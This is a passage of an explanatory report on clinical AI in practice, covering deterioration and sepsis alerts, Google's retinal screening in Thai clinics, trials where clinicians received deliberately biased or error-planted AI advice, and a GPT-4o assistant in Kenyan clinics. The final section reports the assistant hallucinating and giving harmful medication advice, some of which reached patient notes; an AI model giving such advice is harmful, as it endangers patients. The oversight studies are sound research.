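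The drift also affected a measure of care quality. Several offices in the veterans' system track how many high-risk veterans receive palliative care. Among high-risk veterans who had a palliative care visit, the share who neither went into hospital nor died within 90 days rose from 61% for the 2018 scores to 69% for the 2020 scores. The measure itself hardly changed over those years, so managers would not have known from it that the group it covered had changed.

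### A deterioration score that calls a team

The strongest results for any of Epic's scores come from RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital system in New Jersey. It uses the Epic Deterioration Index, which is designed to detect rapid decline from any cause. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) describes the system. Every 15 minutes, the software combines 31 items from the patient's record into a score, including vital signs, laboratory results, nurses' assessments and age. Scores below 30 are green, scores from 30 to 59 are yellow, and scores of 60 or above are red. When a score is red, the software sends a message directly to the phones of the rapid response team, critical-care staff who go to patients on ordinary wards. It does not send the message if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response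 or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

Thomas Nahass, Joseph Hanna and colleagues published the evaluation in *NEJM AI* in 2026. It covers 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals, before and after the system went live. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that the share of high-risk patients who died in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the share for whom someone called the rapid response team rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

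After adjustment for differences between the patients in the two periods, the odds ratio for death was 0.82. Odds are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving, so the unadjusted odds ratio is (18.6 ÷ 81.4) ÷ (23.1 ÷ 76.9), or about 0.76. The adjusted ratio is closer to 1, which suggests that patients in the later period were already at somewhat lower risk. Applied to the original death rate of 23.1%, an odds ratio of 0.82 gives about 19.8%, a fall of 3.3 percentage points instead of 4.5. That would still be one death fewer for every 30 high-risk patients, a very large effect if the programme caused it.

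The study's before-and-after comparison can't establish that the alerts drove the reduction, although Pennic writes that it "proved" this. Anything else that improved over the same period could have produced the same figures. RWJBarnabas refined the system at one hospital and then rolled it out rapidly at the other ten, which left little time to compare hospitals that had it with similar ones that didn't. Adjustment accounts only for recorded differences. The high-risk group may also have changed, for instance if trained staff measured vital signs more often and so caught brief score spikes above 60 in less ill patients. Deaths in hospital also fall when more dying patients go home or to a hospice, and a visit from a critical-care team can prompt that decision.

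The size of the effect is also a reason for doubt. About 12 more patients in every 100 saw the rapid response team, and about 3 fewer died. If the extra visits explained the whole difference, more than one in four of them would have to have prevented a death. The training and earlier visits to patients the team would have seen anyway may also have contributed. The researchers credit staff education, greater awareness and alerts together. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, attributed the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm".

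Older and simpler tools have produced similar figures. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) adds up points for abnormal vital signs, and a nurse can work it out on paper. *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, a systematic review, pooled 11 studies of its introduction and found an odds ratio for death of 0.79. Eight of the 11 were before-and-after studies without a control group, the results varied widely, and the reviewers rated the evidence as low certainty. *Epic deterioration index falls short*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a comparison in which NEWS also had a higher AUC than Epic's index. Much of the improvement at the New Jersey hospitals may therefore have come from having an agreed trigger that reliably brings a team to the bedside, whichever score is used. A before-and-after study of one score cannot test this.

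*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) used a stronger design, comparing patients just above and just below the alert threshold at one academic centre that used Epic's index. These patients are almost equally ill, but only those above the threshold set off an alert, so the alert probably caused any sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold. Among 9,938 patients, the study estimated that the alert reduced the risk of a bad outcome by 10.4 percentage points. This is good evidence that the alert changed care, but it applies only to patients near the threshold. The study also counted calls to the rapid response team as bad outcomes, along with cardiac arrest and transfer to intensive care, whereas the purpose of the New Jersey alert was to prompt such calls.

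NEJM Journal Watch reports a randomised trial of a different system, which covered 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% in the units with the system and 0.95% in the others, or one death fewer for every 250 patients. Because the trial assigned units at random, a general improvement in care over time cannot explain the gap. The system analyses what nurses write in the record as they write it, so it relies on clinicians' own suspicions, as the first sepsis model did. This was a weakness in the first model because a warning based on a doctor's antibiotic order only repeats what that doctor already thinks. Clinicians' suspicions can be useful when the warning alerts a doctor to a nurse's concern that the doctor does not yet share.

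### When a useful alert spoils its own test

When staff act on a model's output, they change the outcomes used to judge it. Suppose a deterioration score flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would decline without help. The response team reaches them early and prevents 20 of the declines. The record then contains 20 declines among the 100 flagged patients, so the score's positive predictive value appears to have fallen from 40% to 20%, even though it flagged the same patients.

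In New Jersey, 23.1% of patients with red scores died in hospital before the programme, and 18.6% did afterwards. If a red score is treated as a prediction of death, its positive predictive value fell by 4.5 points, slightly more than the veterans' score lost in four years. An automatic monitor that tracked only positive predictive value would report drift in both systems, even though the fall in New Jersey might have happened because the programme saved lives.

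Retraining can turn the misleading figure into a real fault. A new model trained on the later records would learn that patients with these warning signs usually do well, because the records show the signs and the good outcome but may not clearly show the early visit in between. The model would score such patients lower, the alerts would stop, and the next patients with those signs would deteriorate without an early visit.

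With sepsis, the error can instead make an alert look more accurate than it is, because treatment is part of the definition. Suppose 13 of 100 patients who set off an alert have sepsis, as at Michigan. The alert also prompts doctors to take cultures and start antibiotics in 10 others, whose organs are failing for a different reason. All 10 now meet the Sepsis-3 criteria, so the positive predictive value rises from 13% to 23% although no additional patient had sepsis. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) raised this concern about their own test of the first version in two county emergency departments, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. Live alerts there may have influenced the orders that served as both inputs and labels. They still found poor sensitivity.

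Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the same effect may have inflated their figures for the second version. They offer as reassurance that the rate of sepsis at the four sites did not change when the new model was introduced, and that the sites had already been using alerts from the old one. The second point weakens the first, because the earlier rate may also have included cases that alerts created. The rate could also stay the same while different patients receive the label. A silent trial, in which a model runs on live patients without showing its output to clinicians, would avoid this effect of alerts. The researchers would have preferred to test both versions this way, but could not because the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care.

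## Retinal screening in Thai clinics

Google began testing its eye-disease screening software in Thai clinics in late 2018. Thailand wanted the software because these clinics, like the Kenyan clinics that use a language-model assistant, have few doctors. Septic patients without a usable score from Epic's model were already in hospital, but Thai patients who got no result usually felt well and could be hours from the nearest eye doctor.

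Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The vessels leak or become blocked, and in advanced disease fragile new ones grow and may bleed. Fluid can also swell the centre of the retina, a condition called macular oedema. *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (Yuan and Lee, 2022) identifies this as the main cause of moderate or severe vision loss in people with diabetes. Treatment can preserve sight, but early damage rarely causes symptoms, so people with diabetes need regular screening.

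### The routine before and after

Thailand's health ministry aims to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports about 4.5 million patients and 200 retinal specialists. Meeting the target would mean about 2.7 million screenings a year, or 13,500 for each specialist. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) notes that most patients also live 100 km or more from the provincial hospitals where eye doctors work.

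Under the old routine, a nurse photographed the patient's retinas at a local clinic and sent the pictures to an eye doctor elsewhere. Most nurses could recognise an abnormal eye but not grade the damage. "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it," one told Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020). Their paper, *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, is the main account of the deployment. Nurses emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks, and the doctor usually replied one or two weeks later. Some nurses sent worrying photographs by instant message and got an answer within days, occasionally hours. At worst, the whole process took about 10 weeks.

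Nurses uploaded the photographs to Google's software, which could in principle return a grade and a referral recommendation in under 10 minutes, while the patient was still there. Nurses hoped to get better at reading the photographs by comparing their grades with the software's. Some also hoped its results would support them in arguments with doctors who dismissed their assessments.

### What the researchers saw

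Emma Beede, a user experience researcher at Google, describes the fieldwork in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020). Over eight months, her team regularly visited 11 clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces, where they interviewed nurses and watched them carry out screenings. Such a study can show how a problem arises but gives only a rough idea of how common it is. Because Google both built the software and ran the study, the favourable findings are less credible than the unfavourable ones.

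The software rejected more than a fifth of the photographs as too poor to grade. Its developers had trained it on high-quality images and set it to reject any below a quality threshold, because a blur or a dark patch can hide signs of disease. Nurses in the clinics were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting, and could not reliably produce images of that quality. Retinal photography works best in a darkened room, where the pupil widens and the camera can capture more of the retina. In a bright room, the picture may come out overexposed in the middle and dark at the edges. An eye doctor who knows the clinic's camera can often allow for such flaws.

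Nurses sometimes spent time retaking or editing a rejected photograph. If that failed, the study's original rules required them to refer the patient to an eye specialist, which meant a visit to another clinic on another day. This was hard for patients without a car or paid time off, and nurses resented making the referral when they could see no disease in the picture. Under the old routine, a specialist would have looked at the same photograph and might have found it good enough.

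The software ran on remote servers, so slow internet connections also delayed screening. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m., but the clinic could screen only 10 of them in the first two hours. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that connection failures also forced clinics to reschedule appointments. Hospitals with far more money have the same weakness. Lu, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Deploying clinical machine learning*, interviewed developers and clinicians in Boston and found no standard way to report that a result is missing, so a clinician who has come to rely on the software may keep waiting for a result that will not arrive.

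Some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because they feared patients would have to make long, needless journeys. This may have been good advice for a patient whose eyes looked healthy. But if nurses mostly discouraged those who would have found travel hardest, the patients who remained in the study were better able to attend a hospital than the population the programme was meant to serve.

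### How a strict quality rule can reduce access

The threshold makes the software return no result on a bad photograph. This avoids some wrong "no disease" results, which can lead to patients losing their sight. Some causes of a bad photograph, such as a cataract, also need an eye doctor's attention. The threshold improves measured accuracy too, because accuracy tests usually count only the photographs that receive a grade. The 2019 study by Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues tested the software on gradable images alone, so it could not have revealed the problem the nurses met.

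Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have sight-threatening disease. The software rejects the photographs of 200 people, including 20 with the disease, and detects 90% of the disease in the rest. Everyone told that they have the disease goes to hospital, but half of those whose photographs are rejected never go. The software then misses 8 of the 80 people with disease and usable photographs, while 10 of the 20 with rejected photographs never see a doctor. Rejecting photographs therefore keeps more people with the disease from seeing a doctor than misreading them does, but the software's measured sensitivity is still 90% because it covers only usable photographs.

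There are at least two alternatives. The developers could loosen the threshold so that the software rejects only 40 people's photographs, and accept a lower sensitivity of 75% on the 160 additional photographs it would then grade. Or the threshold could stay the same and a specialist could review the 200 rejected photographs remotely. In this example, the specialist can correctly read 160 of them and the other 40 people have to travel.

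| Rule for poor photographs | People sent to hospital because of the photograph | Diseased people found | Diseased people missed by the software | Diseased people who never attend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject and refer | 200 | 82 | 8 | 10 |
| Loosen the threshold | 40 | 86 | 12 | 2 |
| Specialist reviews rejects | 40 | 90 | 8 | 2 |

Loosening the threshold lowers the software's measured sensitivity from 90% to 87.5% but still finds four more people with disease. The totals don't show that it also sends four more people with disease home believing their eyes are healthy, whereas someone who skips a hospital visit at least knows they have no result.

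The comparison depends heavily on who attends. Grading a poor photograph finds more disease than rejecting it only if

*s* × *b* > *a*

where *s* is the software's sensitivity on poor photographs, *b* is the share of people who attend after a positive result, and *a* is the share who attend after a failed photograph. In the example, 0.75 × 1 is greater than 0.5. If half of the people with positive results also stayed away, the left side would fall to 0.375 and the strict rule would find slightly more disease than the looser one (46 people against 44). Specialist review would also find 46, with 160 fewer people sent to hospital because of a photograph. So a developer cannot choose the best threshold from the images alone. It takes local attendance figures, and those depend on things like bus routes and wages.

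Michael Abramoff, an eye doctor who heads a company with its own retinal AI, told MIT Technology Review that doctors often disagree. He said an AI system should be part of a process in which people discuss uncertain cases instead of simply rejecting them.

### The accuracy study

The fieldwork ran alongside a prospective study of the software's accuracy, which Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues published in 2022 as *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*. The study covered 7,651 patients at nine primary-care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The software gave its result immediately, and regional retina specialists then checked every image as a safeguard. A panel of three US retina specialists supplied the reference diagnoses.

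For sight-threatening disease, the software had a sensitivity of 91.4%, against 84.8% for the regional specialists. Specificity was almost identical, at 95.4% and 95.5%. This is good evidence that the software could read photographs from ordinary Thai clinics about as well as a specialist, and much stronger evidence than the earlier test on stored images. The software's advantage in sensitivity is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 87.1% to 95.0%, about as wide as a sample of 200 people with the disease would give, so the comparison probably rests on far fewer patients than the study's total. Google and Rajavithi Hospital in Bangkok, where the lead researcher works, paid for the study.

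The study appeared two years after the fieldwork, but its patients visited the clinics during the same period, so it is not evidence that Google had solved the problems the nurses described. The system could be highly accurate while frequently rejecting images because accuracy is measured only for patients who receive a grade. The study also excluded people whose eyes nobody could photograph. It referred 2,412 patients (31.5%), for reasons that included ungradable images and poor eyesight as well as retinal disease.

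In the journal's commentary on the study, Yuan and Lee called its supposed advantages for care "implied but unproven". One was that patients would be more likely to attend a referral if they heard about it immediately, and the choice between the rules in the example depends on this assumption. They also doubted that the safeguard would carry over to routine use, because the national programme's usual graders are not retina specialists. Even a patient willing to attend may find no specialist care available.

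### What changed afterwards

The clearest fix was a change to the protocol that left the model and the cameras as they were. During the study, the researchers had eye specialists review ungradable images together with the patients' medical records, and nurses no longer had to refer all of those patients. Beede reports that this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety, though she gives no figures. The change also returned some work to the specialists whose shortage had prompted the project, and patients with poor photographs presumably had to wait for an answer again.

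In April 2020, MIT Technology Review reported that Google might adjust the model to handle imperfect images and that nurses might learn to use their own judgement in borderline cases. In *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*, Google later concluded that training data should reflect the variety of real clinics, including the quality of their data. In 2022, Yuan and Lee wrote that slow internet and faults with cameras or their operation still had no validated solutions. One approach is to sell the camera and software together, as the Taiwanese company Acer Medical (2026) has done at Phuket's provincial hospital with its own software for reading retinal images. This could reduce the mismatch between photographs and model, but the company's announcement shows only that a sale took place, not that fewer images were rejected.

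The Thai health ministry has since run a trial of AI screening that measured some of what the accuracy study left out. According to the trial's registration, which Syfrah (2022) reproduces, the main outcomes are the share of patients who attend their referrals, the system's downtime and failure rate, and its cost.

Google moved from running studies to licensing the model. *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings* announced three partners for India and Thailand, which still had to seek local regulatory approval. The plan with the Thai partner, a medical-imaging company called Perceptra, was to provide about 1 million free screenings in poorer Thai communities over 10 years (Google, 2025). That averages 100,000 a year. Google says Thailand has 6 million people with diabetes, so the plan would provide less than 3% of the screenings needed to meet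 the 60% target. Perceptra (2026) reports that more than 630 Thai hospitals were using its chest X-ray reader by August 2026, which shows that it can distribute software widely, but that figure does not cover retinal screening. The plan is also measured in screenings, and a patient can be screened without getting a usable result or reaching a doctor who can treat the disease.

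## Experiments in which clinicians receive wrong advice

In Google's Thai accuracy study, regional specialists checked every image after the software had graded it. Many clinical AI systems depend on this kind of check, often called "human in the loop". According to BMJ (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that oversight relies too much on such human review (The Regulatory Review, *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, 2026).

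Clinicians' review of AI advice works as a check only if they notice when the advice is wrong. Researchers can test this by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice and measuring automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine when one's own judgement or the evidence should overrule it.

### A deliberately biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran such a test, published in *JAMA* in 2023, with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. As The Hospitalist describes the task, each clinician worked through nine vignettes about patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and the clinician judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was present. Clinicians assessed the first two vignettes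 without AI, with a baseline accuracy of 73%. The next six included a model's ratings for the three diseases, and the last included advice from a hypothetical colleague.

Some of the ratings came from a standard model, trained to be reasonably accurate, and others from models that the researchers deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. The researchers also randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see each rating with a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on most. The other 231 saw the ratings alone.

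| Source of the advice | Change in accuracy without heatmap | Change in accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With three judgements per patient, a loss of 11.3 points is about one extra wrong answer for every three patients. Most of the loss was in specificity, so clinicians were mainly accepting diagnoses of diseases the patients did not have. The heatmaps recovered 2.2 points, which could be due to chance.

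Biased advice also lowered clinicians' accuracy much more than sound advice raised it. On these figures, if a model gave biased advice for about 20% of patients [2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3)] and sound advice for the rest, clinicians who saw no heatmaps would be no more accurate with the model than without it.

The experiment was a web survey, and its participants were younger than the average clinician. On a ward, doctors can examine the patient again, order another test or see whether a treatment works, and any of these might expose the error. But they also have less time and more interruptions, which might make the error harder to notice. The study is strong evidence that clinicians follow biased advice, but it can't show how often they would do so in practice or how many patients would be harmed.

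### Why the heatmaps did not help

The FDA's guidance asks developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In Jabbour's study, the heatmaps for the age-biased model highlighted bone, which loses density with age, instead of the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team thought this was obvious and expected participants to stop relying on the model.

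However, a heatmap shows only which parts of an image influenced the model, and the clinician has to work out why they mattered. To catch this bias, she had to notice the highlighted bones, guess that the model was using bone density, and realise that it was using density to estimate age. Even then, she might have thought the rating reasonable, since pneumonia is more common in old people. The researchers point out that other clinicians might understand such explanations better than those who make treatment decisions on a ward.

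Heatmaps add little even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with a model's prediction, then with the prediction and a heatmap. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with both. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and practice may explain some of it, since the heatmap always came third. The review also covers a survey of 97 clinicians who gave one type of heatmap high ratings for clarity and trust. An explanation that raises trust without helping clinicians find errors could make automation bias worse.

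*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) proposes running several explanation methods on the same image and treating disagreement between them as a warning. That could reveal an unreliable heatmap, but it probably wouldn't have revealed Jabbour's biased model. The model relied on bone, so good explanation methods should all have highlighted the bone.

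### Wrong advice from language models

An LLM's fluent explanations are easier to follow than a heatmap but can be just as misleading. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate an LLM's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

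Physicians who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations included planted errors averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. The errors affected half of the cases, so if the groups did equally well on the other half, the adjusted difference on the affected cases was about 28 points.

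The trial had no group working without ChatGPT. Some of the 14-point gap between the group given good advice and the group given partly bad advice may therefore reflect help that the second group missed, rather than harm from being misled. Jabbour's study can separate these effects because it measured a baseline.

The planted errors were also unusually frequent, so a physician who caught one had good reason to check the rest. A physician whose assistant is wrong once a week may have little reason to stay alert, so a more accurate model could make each remaining error harder to catch. *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's protocol, lists long shifts and diffusion of responsibility among the likely causes of automation bias, and a 75-minute exercise doesn't reproduce either very well.

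### When a clinician and a model do better together

Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice, which Hagiwara and colleagues list as a separate hazard, algorithm aversion. It may partly explain the result of *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, another randomised trial. Physicians who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources, such as reference works and web searches, and chance could explain the difference. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources, so physicians who could use it gained little of that advantage.

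BMJ's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) says that results like this contradict a basic expectation in medical informatics that a person and a computer will do better together. It also cautions that such studies cover much less than clinical practice does. In a written case, someone has already selected the relevant findings and described the patient in text, which suits an LLM well.

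Some arithmetic shows why it is hard for a clinician to improve on a good model. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the model is right, *c* the share of its wrong answers that the clinician corrects, and *r* the share of its right answers that she replaces with wrong ones. Then

joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

and the pair does better than the model alone only if

(1 − *a*)*c* > *ar*

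Suppose a clinician corrects half of a model's errors. If the model is right 70% of the time, she can change up to 21% of its right answers to wrong ones before she becomes less accurate than the model alone. If it is right 90% of the time, she can change only 5.6%. A clinician who is generally sceptical will therefore do worse than a very good model, even though she catches many of its errors. To improve on the model, she has to be sceptical mainly when it is wrong, and she has the best chance of doing that if she knows something the model doesn't, for example from examining the patient.

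The neurosurgeons and the clinicians who used Jabbour's standard model were more accurate with AI than without it, but this does not show that they and the AI together were more accurate than the AI alone.

The broadest evidence on LLMs is a 2026 meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues of clinicians working with them. According to Sebin and Karaman Sebin's summary, LLMs may bring benefits, but these depend on the task, and substantial uncertainty remains across outcomes. The meta-analysis therefore does not support the general assumption that involving a clinician makes an LLM safe, or that LLMs improve clinicians' performance.

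### Repeated prompts and loss of skill

In these experiments each clinician sees only a few cases, but in practice a clinician may use the same tool for years. Most of the evidence on longer use comes from AI-assisted colonoscopy, in which doctors look mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin give the example of doctors who responded less as prompts were repeated. Huang and colleagues (2026) observed this decline over a sequence of procedures. It is a case of alert fatigue, which ward staff also experience with repeated sepsis alerts.

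False alarms probably reduce the benefit of AI assistance. *The Crying Wolf Effect in AI-Assisted Colonoscopy* compares two highly sensitive systems that differed in how often they marked healthy tissue. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.3% of patients without AI, 50.4% with the system that raised fewer false alarms, and 43.4% with the other. The researchers attribute the second system's lack of benefit to doctors paying less attention after many false alarms, though the systems may have differed in other ways too. Tests of the software alone would have shown that both were good at finding adenomas.

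Alert fatigue and automation bias need opposite corrections. If a hospital tells its staff to be more suspicious of AI, they may accept wrong advice less often but also ignore correct prompts more often.

Long use of AI might also weaken the skill that the clinician is supposed to contribute. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined this in colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of these patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards. If AI caused the fall, human checking becomes less reliable the longer a hospital uses the system, and patients are worse off whenever the software is unavailable.

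However, the study was observational and compared two periods, so a change in patients, staffing or workload could have produced the same fall. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill. Doctors used to the software may instead have searched less carefully without it, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. Sebin and Karaman Sebin say that loss of skill remains poorly quantified, and they call for studies that measure the same clinicians repeatedly and for planned periods with the software switched off. Such studies could show whether detection recovers.

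### What real oversight requires

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen (2026) argue that a clinician's involvement does not amount to oversight by itself. Duke Health's *Comment* lists their four conditions:

- The clinician knows enough about the system to judge its output.
- She has the time and attention to assess it.
- She has the authority to challenge it.
- She can intervene in practice, in a way that changes what happens to the patient.

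The conditions help explain some of the failures. Jabbour's participants had the authority to reject the model's ratings but didn't know that one model was using age. A doctor who gets dozens of alerts a day may know the system well but have no time to assess each one. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to build the conditions into how they buy, run and retire AI systems, so that safety doesn't depend on individual vigilance.

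The four conditions seem necessary, but the Pakistani trial suggests they are not sufficient. Its physicians had 20 hours of training, averaged 12.5 minutes per case and were free to ignore ChatGPT, but the planted errors still lowered their scores. Knowing in general how LLMs fail was not enough for them to identify which of the six recommendations were wrong.

Some faults also can't be seen by looking at one patient at a time. The care-management algorithm that predicted cost had such a fault, and doctors who reviewed one candidate at a time barely corrected it. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, call human oversight "symbolic reassurance" and argue that a single reviewer will miss harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once.

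### Liability and time for review

A clinician who approves wrong advice may be liable for the result because, according to *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine*, she makes the final decision and is supposed to check the advice first. Hospitals may share liability if they deploy untested tools or fail to train staff, and developers may be liable for a flawed model. How to divide the responsibility is unsettled.

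LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, asked 136 US clinicians who prescribe about AI that would prescribe without a clinician reviewing each decision. Utah is already piloting such a system to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. Support was 5% or less for new prescriptions and for renewals of high-risk drugs. It was highest, at 23.5%, for renewals of low-risk drugs in patients without complex conditions.

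The survey also described cases in which a patient came to harm and asked who was responsible. Respondents blamed organisations (AI companies, health systems and regulators) more than individuals. They accepted more responsibility when the AI had communicated its uncertainty and passed the case to a clinician, who then agreed with the AI. They seem willing to take responsibility for a decision they had a real chance to make. But these are opinions about hypothetical cases from people who responded to mailing lists, 86% of whom already used AI at work.

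Clinicians need time to decide for themselves, and AI doesn't reliably free up that time. In the GPT-4 trial, physicians with the LLM spent a median of 519 seconds on each case and those without it spent 565, a difference that chance could explain. If a hospital buys an assistant so that clinicians can see more patients per hour, they may lose the time they need to check its advice. LaRocco and colleagues warn that clinicians could then be liable for actions they can't realistically verify.

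### Withholding doubtful advice and other remedies

One remedy is to show no advice when it is likely to be wrong. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2023 study in which selectively withholding recommendations reduced automation bias. LaRocco's respondents wanted the display to depend on the reason for the model's uncertainty. They preferred a summary of the competing options when the evidence did not clearly favor one treatment, but more of them preferred no recommendation when the model had been trained on too few similar cases.

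Withholding a model's advice helps only if clinicians do better on those cases without it. Suppose clinicians follow any advice they see and are right 73% of the time on their own, as in Jabbour's baseline. If a system withholds advice on 20 cases, they will get about 15 right. Patients benefit if the model would have been right in 10 of those cases, but are worse off if it would have been right in 18. Withholding advice can also cause delays, as it did for Thai patients whose photographs the software rejected.

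The system must therefore detect the cases in which it performs poorly, and Jabbour's age-biased model shows how difficult that is. The model rated pneumonia as likely in every patient over 80, and a rule that withheld only uncertain ratings would not have withheld those.

A second remedy is to have other models check the advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians with AI training. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and its recommendations again contained planted errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average rating of three LLMs from different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who saw the recommendations alone.

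The result is promising, but the physicians got both cues together, so it's unclear which one helped. The traffic light may also work less well in practice, because the researchers inserted the errors by hand, and an independent model has a good chance of spotting such errors. LLMs learn from much the same text, so they are more likely to share the mistakes they make naturally, and the light could then be green for a wrong answer.

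Both remedies still rely on the clinician to catch the remaining errors. Jabbour recommends validating models before deployment to find biased behaviour. At that stage, a developer can compare the model's ratings with the actual diagnoses for thousands of patients above and below 80. A clinician who sees a high pneumonia rating for a single 82-year-old patient cannot make that comparison.

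## A language-model assistant in Kenyan primary care

In the experiments with wrong advice, researchers knew which recommendations were wrong because they had planted the errors, whereas a clinic that uses a language model every day has no list of the model's errors. The fullest record of everyday use comes from Penda Health, a private social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, which introduced an assistant, AI Consult, in February 2024. AI Consult sends the clinician's notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which comments on the diagnosis and treatment.

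Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers rather than doctors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinical officers study for three years and complete a one-year supervised internship. They then diagnose and prescribe independently, for patients of every age and with almost any complaint. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), who ran a randomised trial of the tool, report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich OECD countries. A clinical officer who is unsure about a case often has no senior colleague to ask. An assistant can therefore help more here than in a large hospital, but there are also fewer people to catch its mistakes.

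### A button that clinicians had to press

Clinicians using the first version of the assistant clicked a button and chose a type of feedback, such as a long commentary, a one-paragraph summary or a treatment plan. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) studied 258,106 visits and found that the share with at least one request rose from 4% to 47% over eight months.

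They also spoke to 42 staff. Seven said they had been sceptical or afraid at first, including of being replaced by the tool, but that this eased with training and help from colleagues. Others complained about slow internet connections and recommendations for medicines that aren't available in Kenya. Several clinicians used the button only when a case seemed difficult. This saves time, but a clinician who is confident and wrong sees no reason to use it. Obong'o and colleagues concluded that developers should look for alternatives to a tool that works only on request.

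Clinicians rated 31% of the responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. These ratings are weak evidence of safety, because a clinician who doesn't notice that advice is harmful may well rate it positively.

### Which advice reached the final notes

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) recruited Kenyan doctors to review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. For each visit, the doctors compared the clinician's original note, the model's response and the final note.

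Hallucinations, meaning fabricated or clinically inaccurate content, appeared in 50 responses (3.4%). Some came from unfamiliarity with local practice. Clinicians at Penda write "FGC" for "fair general condition", but the model expanded it to "female genital circumcision". It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, though the reviewers considered this normal in Nairobi, where the air is thinner at about 1,800 metres above sea level. The first mistake is easy to spot, but the second looks like ordinary medical caution, and a clinician who believed it could send a healthy patient for tests.

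Harmful recommendations were more common than hallucinations. The reviewers found them in 115 responses (7.8%) and classed 37 as major concerns and 78 as minor. The most frequent problem was an inappropriate medicine. The harmful advice appeared in the final note in 67 of the 115 cases, fully in 25 and partly in 42.

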